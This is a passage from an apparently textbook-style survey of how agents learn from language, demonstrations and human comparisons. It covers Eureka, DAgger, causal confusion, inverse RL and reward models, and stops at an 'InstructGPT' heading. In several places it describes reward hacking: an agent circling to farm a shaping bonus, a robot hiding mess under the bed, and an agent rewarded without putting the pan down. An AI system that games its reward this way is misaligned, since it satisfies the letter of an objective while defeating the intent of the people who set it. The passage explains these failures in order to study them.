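| As a reward, with an exact planner | 66.9% | 51.9% | 36.4% |
| As a reward, learning by trial and error | 8.0% | 7.7% | 8.0% |

The exact planner had a complete model of each house. Without one, the agent almost never found the reward by chance, and its advantage in new houses disappeared. So a reward function carries over well to new places, but it only helps an agent that can plan or practise effectively there. Fu and colleagues accept that mapping words directly to actions may be better where practice would be too slow or too dangerous.

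Reward functions can also carry over to a different body. In *Grounding English Commands to Reward Functions* (MacGlashan, Babes-Vroman and colleagues, 2015), a system learned commands from demonstrations and transferred them to a robot with a different set of actions. That robot could not have used a recorded sequence of the original actions.

### Learning what the words mean

To turn "take the yellow chair to the red room" into a reward function, an agent has to know what "yellow" and "chair" refer to. In 2014, MacGlashan, Littman and colleagues, in *Training an Agent to Ground Commands with Reward and Punishment*, taught an agent such meanings through praise and blame alone. They gave it two types of task, going to a room and taking an object to a room. Each was a reward function with blanks, for example

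$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if object } o \text{ is in room } r \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The command fills in the blanks, so $o$ must be a yellow chair and $r$ must be red. The agent used an early machine-translation model to learn which English word went with which symbol, treating the symbols as a foreign language.

When the agent receives a command, it calculates how probable each task is, plans for the most probable one and starts to carry out the plan. The trainer's reactions change the probabilities, and the agent switches tasks if another one becomes more probable. At the end of the session, it updates the meanings it assigns to words.

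The researchers assumed that the trainer would let 70% of actions pass without comment and misjudge 10%. A correct step for the intended task then receives praise with probability 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, and a wrong step with probability 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. Suppose the red room and the blue room are at first equally likely to be the goal, and the agent steps towards the red one. A single "good" makes the red room nine times as probable as the blue one. The agent treats praise only as evidence about the task, so it has no reason to repeat a step just to be praised again.

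After seven training commands, the agent correctly carried out all five test commands in a new layout, including two that involved combinations it had never seen, a purple chair and a blue bag. But the only trainer was one of the researchers, who chose to teach room colours first. The agent also had to plan for every possible task, which becomes impractical in a richer environment.

Some commands specify an order, such as going to the table and then to the fridge. Wang (2020), in *Interactive Reinforcement Learning from Human Language and Evaluative Feedback Through Task Decomposition*, translated spoken-style English into temporal logic, a formal language that can express these goals with operators such as "always" and "eventually".

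### When to instruct and when to describe

Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, modelled the choice between commands and descriptions as a problem for a guide advising a tourist who is picking mushrooms. They call a command that names a specific action an instruction. The value of a mushroom is the sum of the values of its features:

$$R(a, w) = w^\top \phi(a)$$

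Here $\phi(a)$ lists which features mushroom $a$ has, and $w$ gives the value of each feature. Green is worth +2, blue −2, spotted +1 and striped −1, while red and solid are worth 0. A spotted green mushroom is therefore worth +3. Each patch contains three of the nine kinds of mushroom, and the tourist picks one.

The guide can see the first patch but none of the later ones. The horizon $H$ is the number of patches the tourist will pick from after hearing the advice, so it measures how much the tourist will have to do alone. The guide wants to maximise the tourist's average reward:

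$$U = \frac{1}{H}\,U_{\text{present}} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{H}\right) U_{\text{future}}$$

Suppose the first patch has a solid green mushroom (worth 2), a striped green one (worth 1) and a spotted red one (worth 1). The guide can say "take the solid green one" or "green is +2". For simplicity, assume the tourist follows the advice exactly and picks at random whenever it doesn't settle the choice.

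Following the instruction earns the tourist 2 in the first patch. A third of later patches contain a solid green mushroom, again worth 2. In the rest, the tourist picks at random and gets −0.25 on average, so the average over all later patches is 0.5.

With the description, the tourist averages only 1.5 in the first patch, because they might pick either green mushroom. But 64 of the 84 possible patches contain a green mushroom, worth 2 on average, and a random pick from the other 20 patches averages −1. The average for later patches is (64 × 2 − 20) / 84, or about 1.29.

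| Patches the tourist will visit | Average reward after the instruction | Average reward after the description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.39 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 1.34 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 1.31 |

Sumers and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated all 84 starting patches. They also found that instructions become more useful as patches get bigger, because a single feature is less likely to pick out the best mushroom.

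The researchers then had 99 people play the guide. Each advised 28 tourists, who would each visit one, two or four patches. The guides mostly gave instructions to tourists visiting one patch and descriptions to the others. They never saw how well the tourists did, so they relied on their own sense of what would help.

People differed from the model in one respect. In the model, a guide who cares only about the tourist's reward should sometimes exaggerate and say that spotted is +2, because a tourist who sometimes makes mistakes follows a stronger claim more reliably. Real guides almost always gave the true value.

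### Literal and pragmatic listeners

A literal listener uses only the conventional meaning of the words. After "take the solid green one", it knows only to take a solid green mushroom when it sees one. A pragmatic listener also considers why the speaker chose those words. The guide preferred the solid green mushroom to the striped green one, so the listener can infer that solid is probably better than striped, which is useful even in a patch with no green mushrooms.

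The pragmatic listener gets there by Bayesian inference. For an utterance $u$ in patch $s$,

$$P(w \mid s, u) \propto P(w) \sum_H P(H)\,P(u \mid w, s, H)$$

For each possible combination of feature values and horizon, it calculates how likely a helpful speaker would be to say $u$. An instruction suggests that the speaker is thinking about the present patch, while a description suggests that they are thinking further ahead.

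Sumers and colleagues gave the experiment's 2,772 pieces of advice to several listeners. They also started a reinforcement learning agent from what each listener had inferred and measured the agent's regret, which is the reward it lost over 25 choices compared with always picking the best mushroom.

| Listener | Average reward in future patches | Regret after 25 choices |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | – | 12.14 |
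| Literal | 0.79 | 10.23 |
| Pragmatic, assumes a horizon of 1 | 0.83 | 9.76 |
| Pragmatic, assumes a horizon of 4 | 0.91 | 9.67 |
| Pragmatic, infers the horizon | 0.94 | 9.55 |
| Pragmatic, knows the true horizon | 0.93 | 9.42 |

A single piece of advice cut regret by 16% to 22%. The agent still had to learn by trial and error, but it made fewer poor choices.

A pragmatic listener can go wrong if it misjudges whether the speaker's advice is meant for the present patch or the whole trip. Suppose the first patch contains three red mushrooms and the guide says "take the spotted red one", which is worth only 1. A listener who assumes the advice was meant for the whole trip may conclude that spotted red mushrooms are among the best anywhere, when this one was only the best of a poor patch. If the guide does mean the advice for the whole trip, a listener who assumes it applies only to the present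 patch learns too little from it.

Compared with literal listening, pragmatic inference (with an inferred horizon) raised the future reward from an instruction by 0.42 on average but lowered the reward from a description by 0.07. The listener also made errors with descriptions because it modelled the speaker as exaggerating, while the guides were honest. When a guide truthfully said "spotted is +1", the listener still treated +2 as a real possibility and so discounted the statement.

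### Feedback in free language

The mushroom guides chose their advice from menus, but in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2020), teachers could type whatever they liked. In each of 104 pairs, a learner steered a robot to collect coloured shapes whose values only the teacher could see. In 63% of rounds, teachers praised or criticised what the learner had just done. They described the shapes in 34% and said what the learner should have done in 6%. They tended to start with descriptions and switch to praise as the learner improved.

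The researchers built an algorithm that measures how positive a message is and identifies which features it is about. "Good job" is about everything the learner has just collected, "top left would have been better" is about the objects in that corner, and "yellow is bad" is about yellow. The algorithm then adjusts its estimates of what those features are worth. A pragmatic version also treats a bare mention, such as "pink circles", as positive, and lowers its estimates for any features the teacher leaves out.

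With new human teachers, the literal version earned 34.7% of the highest possible score and the pragmatic version 42.8%. Human learners, who had the advantage of seeing their own scores, had earned 44.3%. When the researchers trained the pragmatic version on one kind of message at a time and tested it on a separate set of levels, it scored 58.2% with descriptions, 50.4% with praise and criticism, and 31.7% with corrections.

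### "Clean the room"

Suppose someone tells a household robot to clean the room, and the quickest way to make the room look clean is to push everything under the bed. If the robot's reward is 1 when no mess is visible and 0 otherwise, hiding the mess is the better policy. With a discount factor of 0.9, hiding it in 5 steps has a return of 0.66, while putting everything away in 20 steps has 0.14.

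A step-by-step instruction ("put the socks in the basket") would prevent this, but it would be no use in a room without socks. A description such as "things under the bed still count as mess" rules out one hiding place but not the wardrobe. "Everything should be where I would look for it" rules out both, provided the robot can tell where the person would look.

A pragmatic robot might reason that someone who only wanted the mess out of sight would have said "hide it". That inference is usually right, but could be wrong if guests are due in five minutes. The mushroom model can't resolve this, because each choice in it takes a single step, which leaves no shortcut to find. "Clean the room" is a command, but it leaves nearly all the planning to the listener, so the speaker needs to convey the kind of general information that descriptions provide.

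Fu and colleagues encountered this problem. For commands like "move the pan to the living room", their learned reward functions often rewarded the agent for reaching the living room even if it was still holding the pan. An agent can maximise such a reward without ever putting the pan down.

### Reward functions written by language models

The agent that learned about chairs and bags had to be taught every word. A large language model has already learned from text what "chair" and "clean" usually mean, and it can write code, so it can turn a sentence into a reward function without further teaching.

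Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, showed how far this could go with GPT-4. Their system takes a task description and the simulator's source code, and searches for a good reward function as follows:

1. GPT-4 writes 16 candidate reward functions.
2. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains an agent on each one that runs.
3. A fitness measure, such as the success rate, scores the trained agents.
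4. GPT-4 receives the best candidate, with a record of how each part of its reward changed during training, and writes 16 new versions.

The researchers ran the five-round search five times on each task, for up to 400 training runs per task. The resulting rewards beat those written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks.

Later systems improved the search. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) arranges candidate rewards in a tree, so that the language model can return to an earlier idea instead of always building on the latest winner. With GPT-4o, RF-Agent averaged 2.68 and Eureka 2.00 across seven tasks, on a scale where human-written rewards score 1 and the bare fitness measure scores 0. Most of that gap comes from a single cabinet task on which the human reward barely beat the bare measure. On the other six tasks, the averages are about 1.34 and 1.19. RF-Agent's advantage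 on those six was larger with the weaker GPT-4o mini, at about 1.25 against 0.83.

A single attempt at writing a reward is much less reliable. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 write extra rewards for small grid worlds in which the agent otherwise gets a reward only at the end. In the refined condition, the model received the results of short training runs, with warnings about likely faults, and could revise its code up to three times.

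| Task | No extra reward | One attempt | Refined | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a key, open a door, reach the goal | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| Find a key along a corridor of rooms | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| Cross a gap in a strip of lava | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |

In the door task, one reward function gave +0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles to collect this reward and reached the goal only about 5% of the time. Wang and colleagues call this reward flooding. In the lava task, the agent did better with no extra reward than with the language model's help.

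Much of the benefit of refinement came from telling the model how reward functions tend to fail. In the corridor task, the success rate was 11.5% when the model received just its scores and a request to improve, and 70.7% when it also received a general list of common faults. Wang and colleagues then gave Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro that list and full documentation from the start. Across the three models and two tasks, refinement made no statistically significant difference after correction for multiple comparisons.

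Language models can also write the practice environments. The survey *Weights or Skills?* (2026) describes a system that generated progressively harder obstacle courses, where a simulated robot learned parkour skills that transferred to a real one. Instead of writing a reward, a language model can write the robot's control code directly, which again raises the choice between specifying actions and specifying goals. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) reports that this approach needs only one trial between revisions, while Eureka needs full training runs, but that it performs worse on tasks that benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning.

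Someone still has to decide what counts as success. Eureka can choose between its candidates only because people supplied a fitness measure. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) identifies this dependence as a general limitation of such methods and proposes a system that creates its own measure. Another option is to have a model watch the robot and judge the result, which for "clean the room" would include checking under the bed. However, *RoboReward* (2026) found that models which interpret images and text were far worse at judging robot performance than at judging text or images.

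## Learning by copying demonstrations

Some tasks are easier to demonstrate than to describe. Millions of people can drive, but few could write a reward function for good driving. Imitation learning uses recordings of what demonstrators see and do to train a policy to act as they would.

### Behavioural cloning

The simplest kind of imitation learning, behavioural cloning, treats the recording as a list of questions and answers. Each question is a situation $s_i$, and the answer is the action $a_i$ that the demonstrator took in it. Training adjusts the policy to minimise the loss

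$$L(\theta) = -\sum_i \ln \pi(a_i \mid s_i, \theta)$$

If the policy gives the demonstrator's action a probability of 0.99, that example adds about 0.01 to the loss. At a probability of 0.5 it adds 0.69, and at 0.01 it adds 4.6. Each training step is an instructive update that treats the demonstrator's action as the right answer. Language models learn to predict text by minimizing the same loss.

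Cloning needs no reward function, and the agent doesn't have to explore. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) write in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that imitation learning is widely used in self-driving cars, robot arms and video games because it is easy.

### How small errors compound

A cloned policy's mistakes change what it sees next, unlike those of a network that labels photographs. Suppose a policy learns from recordings of a careful driver, whose car is nearly always in the middle of the lane. The policy steers slightly wrong and the car drifts towards the verge. The recordings contain hardly any examples of a car near the verge, so the policy is more likely to make another mistake, which may take the car even further from anything in the data. This difference between the situations in the training data and those the agent meets when it acts is called distribution shift.

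Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much damage this can do. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that the cloned policy disagrees with the expert in a situation from the expert's own runs. Suppose the task takes $T$ steps and each step costs between 0 and 1. If $C$ is the expected total cost, then

$$C(\text{clone}) \le C(\text{expert}) + T^2\varepsilon$$

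The clone makes $T\varepsilon$ mistakes on average while it is still in situations the expert would meet. In the worst case, it never recovers from a mistake and incurs the maximum loss on every remaining step, for at most $T$ steps. Multiplying the two gives a worst-case loss of $T^2\varepsilon$.

With an error rate of 0.001 and 100 steps, the extra cost can be as high as 10. If mistakes had no effect on later situations, it would be 0.1. Doubling the length of the task raises the first figure to 40 and the second to 0.2. Some problems come close to the worst case. In an example from Matti Kääriäinen, a program learns to predict each item in a sequence from the correct previous item, but in use it has to rely on its own previous prediction. With the same error rate and 100 steps, his formula gives about 4.7 mistakes.

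### DAgger: labelling the learner's own mistakes

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed training the policy on the situations it gets itself into. Their method, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), works as follows:

1. The expert performs the task, and the agent clones a policy from the recording.
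2. The agent performs the task with this policy, mistakes included.
3. The expert labels each situation the agent reached with the action the expert would have taken there.
4. The agent adds the new examples to all the earlier ones and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
5. The agent and the expert repeat steps 2 to 4, and the designer finally keeps the policy that performs best in tests.

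After enough rounds, at least one of the policies satisfies

$$C(\text{DAgger}) \le C(\text{expert}) + uT\varepsilon_N + \text{constant}$$

Here $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards, and $\varepsilon_N$ is the error rate of the single policy that best fits the situations from all $N$ rounds. The number of rounds has to grow roughly in proportion to $uT$, and the proof requires a strongly convex loss function.

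If $u = 1$ and $\varepsilon_N = 0.001$, the main term for 100 steps is 0.1, compared with 10 for cloning. This slightly overstates DAgger's advantage, because the constant can be larger than 0.1. Also, $\varepsilon_N$ may be higher than $\varepsilon$, because the learner's own situations are more varied than the expert's. The guarantee also depends on mistakes being recoverable. A driver who drifts can steer back, so $u$ is small. But if one wrong action ruins the rest of the task, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is no better than cloning's.

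Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game in which the kart can fall off a track floating in space. The policy received an image of 25 by 19 pixels and set the steering five times a second, while the kart moved at a fixed speed. A human expert supplied the correct steering, and each round added one lap, or about 1,000 examples. With plain cloning, more laps from the expert did not reduce the number of falls, because the expert's laps were similar and rarely showed how to recover. The DAgger policy almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after fifteen.

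In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with full access to the state of the game. The cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles because the planner always jumped well before it reached one, so the data had no examples of what to do right next to an obstacle. Under DAgger, Mario also got stuck in the early rounds, but the planner labelled those situations with the action it would take, and later policies learned to jump free. The best version travelled 3,030 units on average through stages about 4,250 units long. In that version, the planner took some of the actions during the early rounds, so the data didn't fill up with near-identical examples of Mario being stuck.

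DAgger uses no reward, but its agent does learn from interaction. As in reinforcement learning, the agent's own actions determine which situations it learns about, and its data include the consequences of its mistakes. However, the expert's labels are instructive feedback, so the agent can learn to correct its own errors but cannot discover that the expert is wrong.

This approach requires an expert who stays available. Collecting the labels for a self-driving car can also be dangerous, because a half-trained policy has to drive. *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics* (Celemin, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues, 2022) surveys methods in which people give other kinds of help while the robot is acting, such as small corrections or ratings. Other methods let a person take over the controls when a robot is about to fail.

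### When cloning copes with long tasks

Foster and colleagues showed that the $T^2\varepsilon$ bound doesn't necessarily mean cloning is bad at long tasks, although many researchers had read it that way. The error rate need not stay the same as the task gets longer. A policy with an error rate of 0.001 departs from the expert at some point in about 10% of 100-step runs, but in about 63% of 1,000-step runs. Longer demonstrations are therefore more likely to expose a bad policy during training. If the agent uses the same network at every step, whatever it learns from one part of a demonstration also helps with the rest.

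Foster and colleagues proved that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a policy cloned with the logarithmic loss satisfies

$$J(\text{expert}) - J(\text{clone}) \le \frac{8R\,\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $J$ is the expected total reward, $R$ is the highest possible total, $n$ is the number of demonstrations and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner can choose from. The length of the task, $T$, does not appear in the formula. If the only reward is 1 for success at the end, the guarantee is the same for 50 steps as for 500. If every step can earn a reward of 1, then $R = T$ and the loss grows in proportion to $T$ rather than $T^2$.

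The proof counts whole runs instead of single steps. If the clone matches the expert throughout a run, it loses nothing, and if it departs at any step, it loses at most $R$. The clone and the expert meet the same situations up to the first departure, so a departure is equally likely whichever of them is in control. The expert's runs alone are therefore enough to estimate the probability of a departure.

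The result requires an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, a set of policies that includes the expert's own, and a network that doesn't have to learn each step separately. Under these conditions, no interactive method, including DAgger, can improve on cloning for every set of policies. If the expert acts partly at random and every step earns reward, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the length.

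Foster and colleagues tested cloning on the Atari game Beamrider and on making a simulated two-legged figure walk, varying the length of both tasks from 50 to 500 steps. As the tasks got longer, the gap between clone and expert shrank slightly in Beamrider and stayed about the same in walking. In a third task, where a small language model had to close a sequence of open brackets in the right order, the gap grew with length, apparently because longer sequences need a more complex expert.

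Each clone had the same network design as its expert, so it could represent the expert's policy. This isn't guaranteed when the demonstrator is human. The Tux Kart policy was a linear formula applied to a tiny image and probably could not reproduce a person's steering, which may be why more laps didn't help. When the learner can't represent the expert exactly, the remaining error can still be multiplied by the length of the task.

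Interaction can also help for reasons unrelated to task length. Foster and colleagues describe a two-step task in which the expert's first action is very hard to predict, but any mistake is easy to correct at the second step. A cloning agent has to learn the first action, while DAgger can learn just the correction.

### Continuous actions

This reassuring result depends on the clone matching the expert's actions exactly. That is possible in Beamrider, which has only nine actions, but a steering angle can take any value, so a clone will be slightly off at virtually every step.

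Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that such errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in stable systems, where the effect of a small push fades quickly both when nobody is in control and when the expert is. In the worst case, a clone's error in use is proportional to its training error multiplied by $1.05^T$, up to a ceiling, where $T$ is the number of steps. That factor is about 11 after 50 steps and about 130 after 100.

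Their proof constructs two systems, each with its own expert, that can't be distinguished using the recordings. Each expert's way of reacting keeps its own system steady but would destabilise the other. A clone that did nothing would be safe in both, but it would not imitate the expert. Whichever way the clone reacts, its small errors grow in one of the systems.

The result covers every method that learns only from the expert's recordings, even if it is also given the reward, as long as the policy it produces is smooth, depends only on the present state and has at most a fixed amount of randomness. Robotics engineers already use policies that break these conditions. Some choose several actions at a time (action chunking), and others are diffusion policies, which can give probability to several quite different actions. In a simulation of the difficult system, plain cloning built up large errors,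 a diffusion policy did better, and adding chunks of four or eight actions improved the diffusion policy further. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations also prevent errors from growing exponentially.

These are worst cases, and the walking task shows that cloning with continuous actions doesn't always get worse as the task gets longer. But Simchowitz and colleagues show that if the system itself is unstable, no method that uses only the expert's recordings can rule out exponential growth in error unless the recordings are varied enough.

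### Causal confusion

A clone can also predict the expert's actions very well for the wrong reason. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A policy whose input includes the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on. This predicts the recorded driving almost perfectly, because the light is on in nearly every frame where the driver is braking. On the road, the light is off when a pedestrian appears, so the policy doesn't brake, and the light never comes on. A policy whose input leaves out the dashboard has to learn to brake in response to the pedestrian.

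Extra information can therefore make a clone worse. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from an earlier experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, where one policy received the car's recent path as input and the other did not.

| What the policy saw | Prediction error on recorded driving | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present view and recent path | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
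| Present view only | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

The policy with more information predicted the expert better but drove worse. Testing a clone on recordings it hasn't seen would not reveal the problem, because the misleading pattern holds in those recordings too.

The most common misleading clue is the demonstrator's previous action. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes policies that infer this action from recent observations and repeat it. This gives a low training error because demonstrators usually continue what they were just doing, but a car controlled by such a policy may stop at a junction and never set off again.

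To find out which clues matter, the agent has to test them. De Haan and colleagues trained one network with random parts of its input switched off, so it contained a separate policy for each guess about what the expert was responding to. They either asked the expert about the situations in which these policies disagreed most, or ran the policies and kept the one that earned the most reward. Asking the expert this way took far fewer questions than DAgger. DAgger can also fix the confusion, because the expert will label a situation with a pedestrian and no brake light as "brake".

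Causal confusion still affects much newer systems. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) calls it a "standing hazard" of imitation learning and notes that robot models trained to follow written instructions sometimes ignore them and choose actions based on the camera's viewpoint. Researchers have found fixes for particular cases, but according to the paper, nobody has shown that any of them works in another.

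### Inferring the demonstrator's goal

An agent can also use a demonstration to work out what the person wanted and then find its own way to achieve it. Inverse reinforcement learning does the first step by looking for a reward function that explains the person's behaviour. The inferred goal can still apply in a new place where the demonstrator's exact actions would be useless, as can the reward functions that Fu and colleagues learned from commands.

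A common approach assumes that the demonstrator usually, but not always, picks the better action:

$$P(a \mid s, R) \propto e^{Q^*(s,a)/\lambda}$$

Here $Q^*$ is the return from taking action $a$ and then acting as well as possible under reward function $R$. The smaller $\lambda$ is, the more reliably the person picks the best action. The agent multiplies these probabilities over the demonstration and uses Bayes' rule to find which reward functions explain it best.

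Suppose a person stands in the middle of the five-cell corridor, and the observer thinks the person is equally likely to want either end. With a discount factor of 0.9, a step towards the end they want is worth 0.9 and a step away from it is worth 0.729. If $\lambda = 0.1$, someone who wants the right-hand end will step right with probability 0.85, and someone who wants the left-hand end will step right with probability 0.15. A step to the right therefore makes the right-hand goal about 5.5 times as probable as the left-hand one.

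With more than a few candidate goals, the answer is rarely so clear. Ng and Russell, who introduced the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, already recognised that many reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives three reasons for this:

- If every action earns the same reward, all behaviour is equally good, including whatever the person did.
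- Doubling every reward changes no decision.
- Two quite different goals can call for the same actions in the situations the agent happened to see.

The last causes the most trouble in practice. Suppose a robot watches someone carry cups from the table to the sink. The person may want a clear table, cups in the sink, or clean cups. All three goals lead to the same behaviour in that kitchen, but in a kitchen with a dishwasher, a robot that inferred the wrong goal would leave the cups in the wrong place.

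Recording the same behaviour more often does not help identify the reward. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that several reward functions often fit equally well even with unlimited data, and *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) finds that behaviour in a single task can never identify the reward. But an observer can learn much more by watching people who share a goal but face different circumstances or discount the future differently, according to *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021). For the cups, that would mean watching people in several kitchens.

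The ambiguity doesn't always matter. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that an agent only needs a reward function with the same best policies as the true one. Abbeel and Ng proved in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004) that their agent would perform nearly as well as the expert, judged by the expert's own reward, even if it never recovered that reward. An agent that stays in the kitchen where it learned may perform well even if it infers the wrong reward.

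### Showing and doing

Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the demonstrator is only trying to do the task. But someone who wants to teach may perform the task differently. A cook showing a beginner how to prepare chicken may wash their hands with exaggerated care, to make clear that raw meat must not touch the other food.

*Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) tested this with a grid of coloured tiles. Each of three colours was either safe or lost the player 2 points, and a yellow tile was the goal. All participants knew which colours were safe and played for points, but some also knew that another person would watch their moves and then have to apply what they learned on a different grid.

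The players who were just doing the task took efficient routes. Those who were teaching wandered over several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when plain white ones were available, and walked back and forth between safe tiles. On average, they returned to an already visited tile 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 times for the others. Despite these detours, they earned about as many points as the others.

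Ho and colleagues explain this with a model in which the teacher anticipates what an observer will conclude. The probability of choosing a demonstration $j$ to teach reward function $R$ is

$$P_{\text{show}}(j \mid R) \propto P_{\text{observe}}(R \mid j)^{\alpha}$$

where $P_{\text{observe}}$ is the observer's belief after seeing the demonstration and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the teacher favours the clearest one. The same principle explains why 2, 18 and 202 are better examples of even numbers than 2, 2 and 2.

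A standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm recovered the true rewards more accurately from the teaching demonstrations, even though it did not model the demonstrator's intent to teach. The same demonstrations could harm a cloning agent, which would learn to walk back and forth too. Ho, Cushman and colleagues argue that a pause, a repetition or an exaggeration can carry special meaning when the observer understands that the demonstrator is trying to convey something. An observer who recognises the extra steps as teaching can learn from them without copying them.

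Teachers can also choose which demonstrations to give. *Curriculum Design for Teaching via Demonstrations* (Yengera, Devidze and colleagues, 2021) recommends those whose probability under the teacher's policy is highest relative to their probability under the learner's current policy. For example, if a learner driver holds the lane well but never slows down for pedestrians, the teacher would demonstrate braking for a pedestrian instead of driving another lap of an empty road. This strategy sped up learning in a simulated driving task with both cloning and inverse reinforcement learning, but the teacher has to know what the learner would currently do, which usually means watching it try.

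## Learning a reward from human comparisons

An agent can't learn a task by imitation if nobody can demonstrate it. For example, nobody can control the joints of a simulated one-legged robot well enough to demonstrate a backflip, and it is hard to write a reward function for a good backflip. But almost anyone can watch two attempts and say which looks more like a backflip. So people pick the better of two attempts, a network called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the agent trains using the network's output as its reward.

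### Comparing and scoring

Marks out of ten would seem to provide more information than comparisons, because a list of marks can be turned into comparisons but not the other way round. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) tested this in seven experiments with 100 people each. Some participants answered with numbers and the others chose between two options. The researchers then turned the numbers into comparisons and counted the errors in both groups. The results for four of the tasks were as follows.

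| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors when giving numbers | Median time comparing | Median time giving numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Ages of people in photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Spelling mistakes in a text | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |

Comparing was faster and more consistent than scoring in all seven tasks, so people evidently don't compare two things by first scoring each one. People also calibrate their scores differently, so one person's 7 may be another's 5. But a comparison carries at most one bit of information, so scoring can still be better if people's comparisons are not much more reliable than their scores.

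### From choices to scores

To train an agent, the designer has to turn these choices back into numbers. The usual way is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. Suppose each attempt has a positive strength $w$, and the probability that people prefer A to B is A's share of the total, $w_A/(w_A+w_B)$. Writing each strength as $w = e^r$ gives

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B)$$

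Here $r$ is the reward and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The prediction depends only on the difference between the two rewards. If the rewards are equal, people are predicted to choose A half the time. If A's reward is higher by 1, they are predicted to choose it 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 2, 88%. Chess ratings are used in much the same way to predict results from the difference between two players' ratings.

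Because score differences add up, the model also predicts preferences between pairs that nobody has compared. If people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, they should prefer A to C 88% of the time. But the preferences of a real group can form a cycle, which no set of scores can reproduce. If one rater ranks three answers A, B, C, another B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then two out of three prefer A to B, two out of three prefer B to C, and two out of three prefer C to A.

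The formula is based on the same assumption as inverse reinforcement learning, that people usually but not always choose the better option. Metz and colleagues describe a framework that treats demonstrations, corrections and comparisons all as choices from a set of options.

Training adjusts the reward model to minimise

$$L = -\sum \ln \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected})\big)$$

If the model scores the chosen attempt one point higher than the rejected one, the pair adds 0.31 to the loss. If it scores the chosen attempt one point lower, the pair adds 1.31, and the update pushes the chosen score up relative to the rejected one 2.7 times as strongly as in the first case.

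### A backflip from 900 comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, made this practical for deep reinforcement learning. Their system runs three processes at once:

1. The agent acts, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to increase the sum of predicted rewards.
2. The system selects pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long. A person says which clip is better, that they are equally good, or that they can't be compared.
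3. The reward model trains on all the comparisons collected so far.

The reward model predicts a reward for every step, and a clip's score is the sum of these predictions. The agent therefore gets a reward at every step, although people judge only whole clips.

The simulated robot learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons that the researchers made themselves in less than an hour. For eight simulated robot tasks that already had a reward function, they hid the rewards from the agents, and contractors made most of the comparisons. With 700 comparisons, the agents did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward.

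The results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each. The agents improved on most of the games but matched ordinary reinforcement learning on only some. In Q*bert the agent never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, human comparisons worked better than the game's own score. An agent exploring at random rarely overtakes another car, but people gave it credit for getting close.

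The contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, which added up to between 30 minutes and five hours per task. Watching all of a long Atari training run would take weeks. The contractors needed far less time because a reward model scored more than 99% of the agent's experience in their place.

However, people have to keep comparing the agent's behavior throughout training. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start, the agent later reached situations that the reward model had never seen. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless identical rallies. Cloned policies fail because of the same distribution shift, and the remedy resembles DAgger's, since people judge what the agent currently does.

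### InstructGPT

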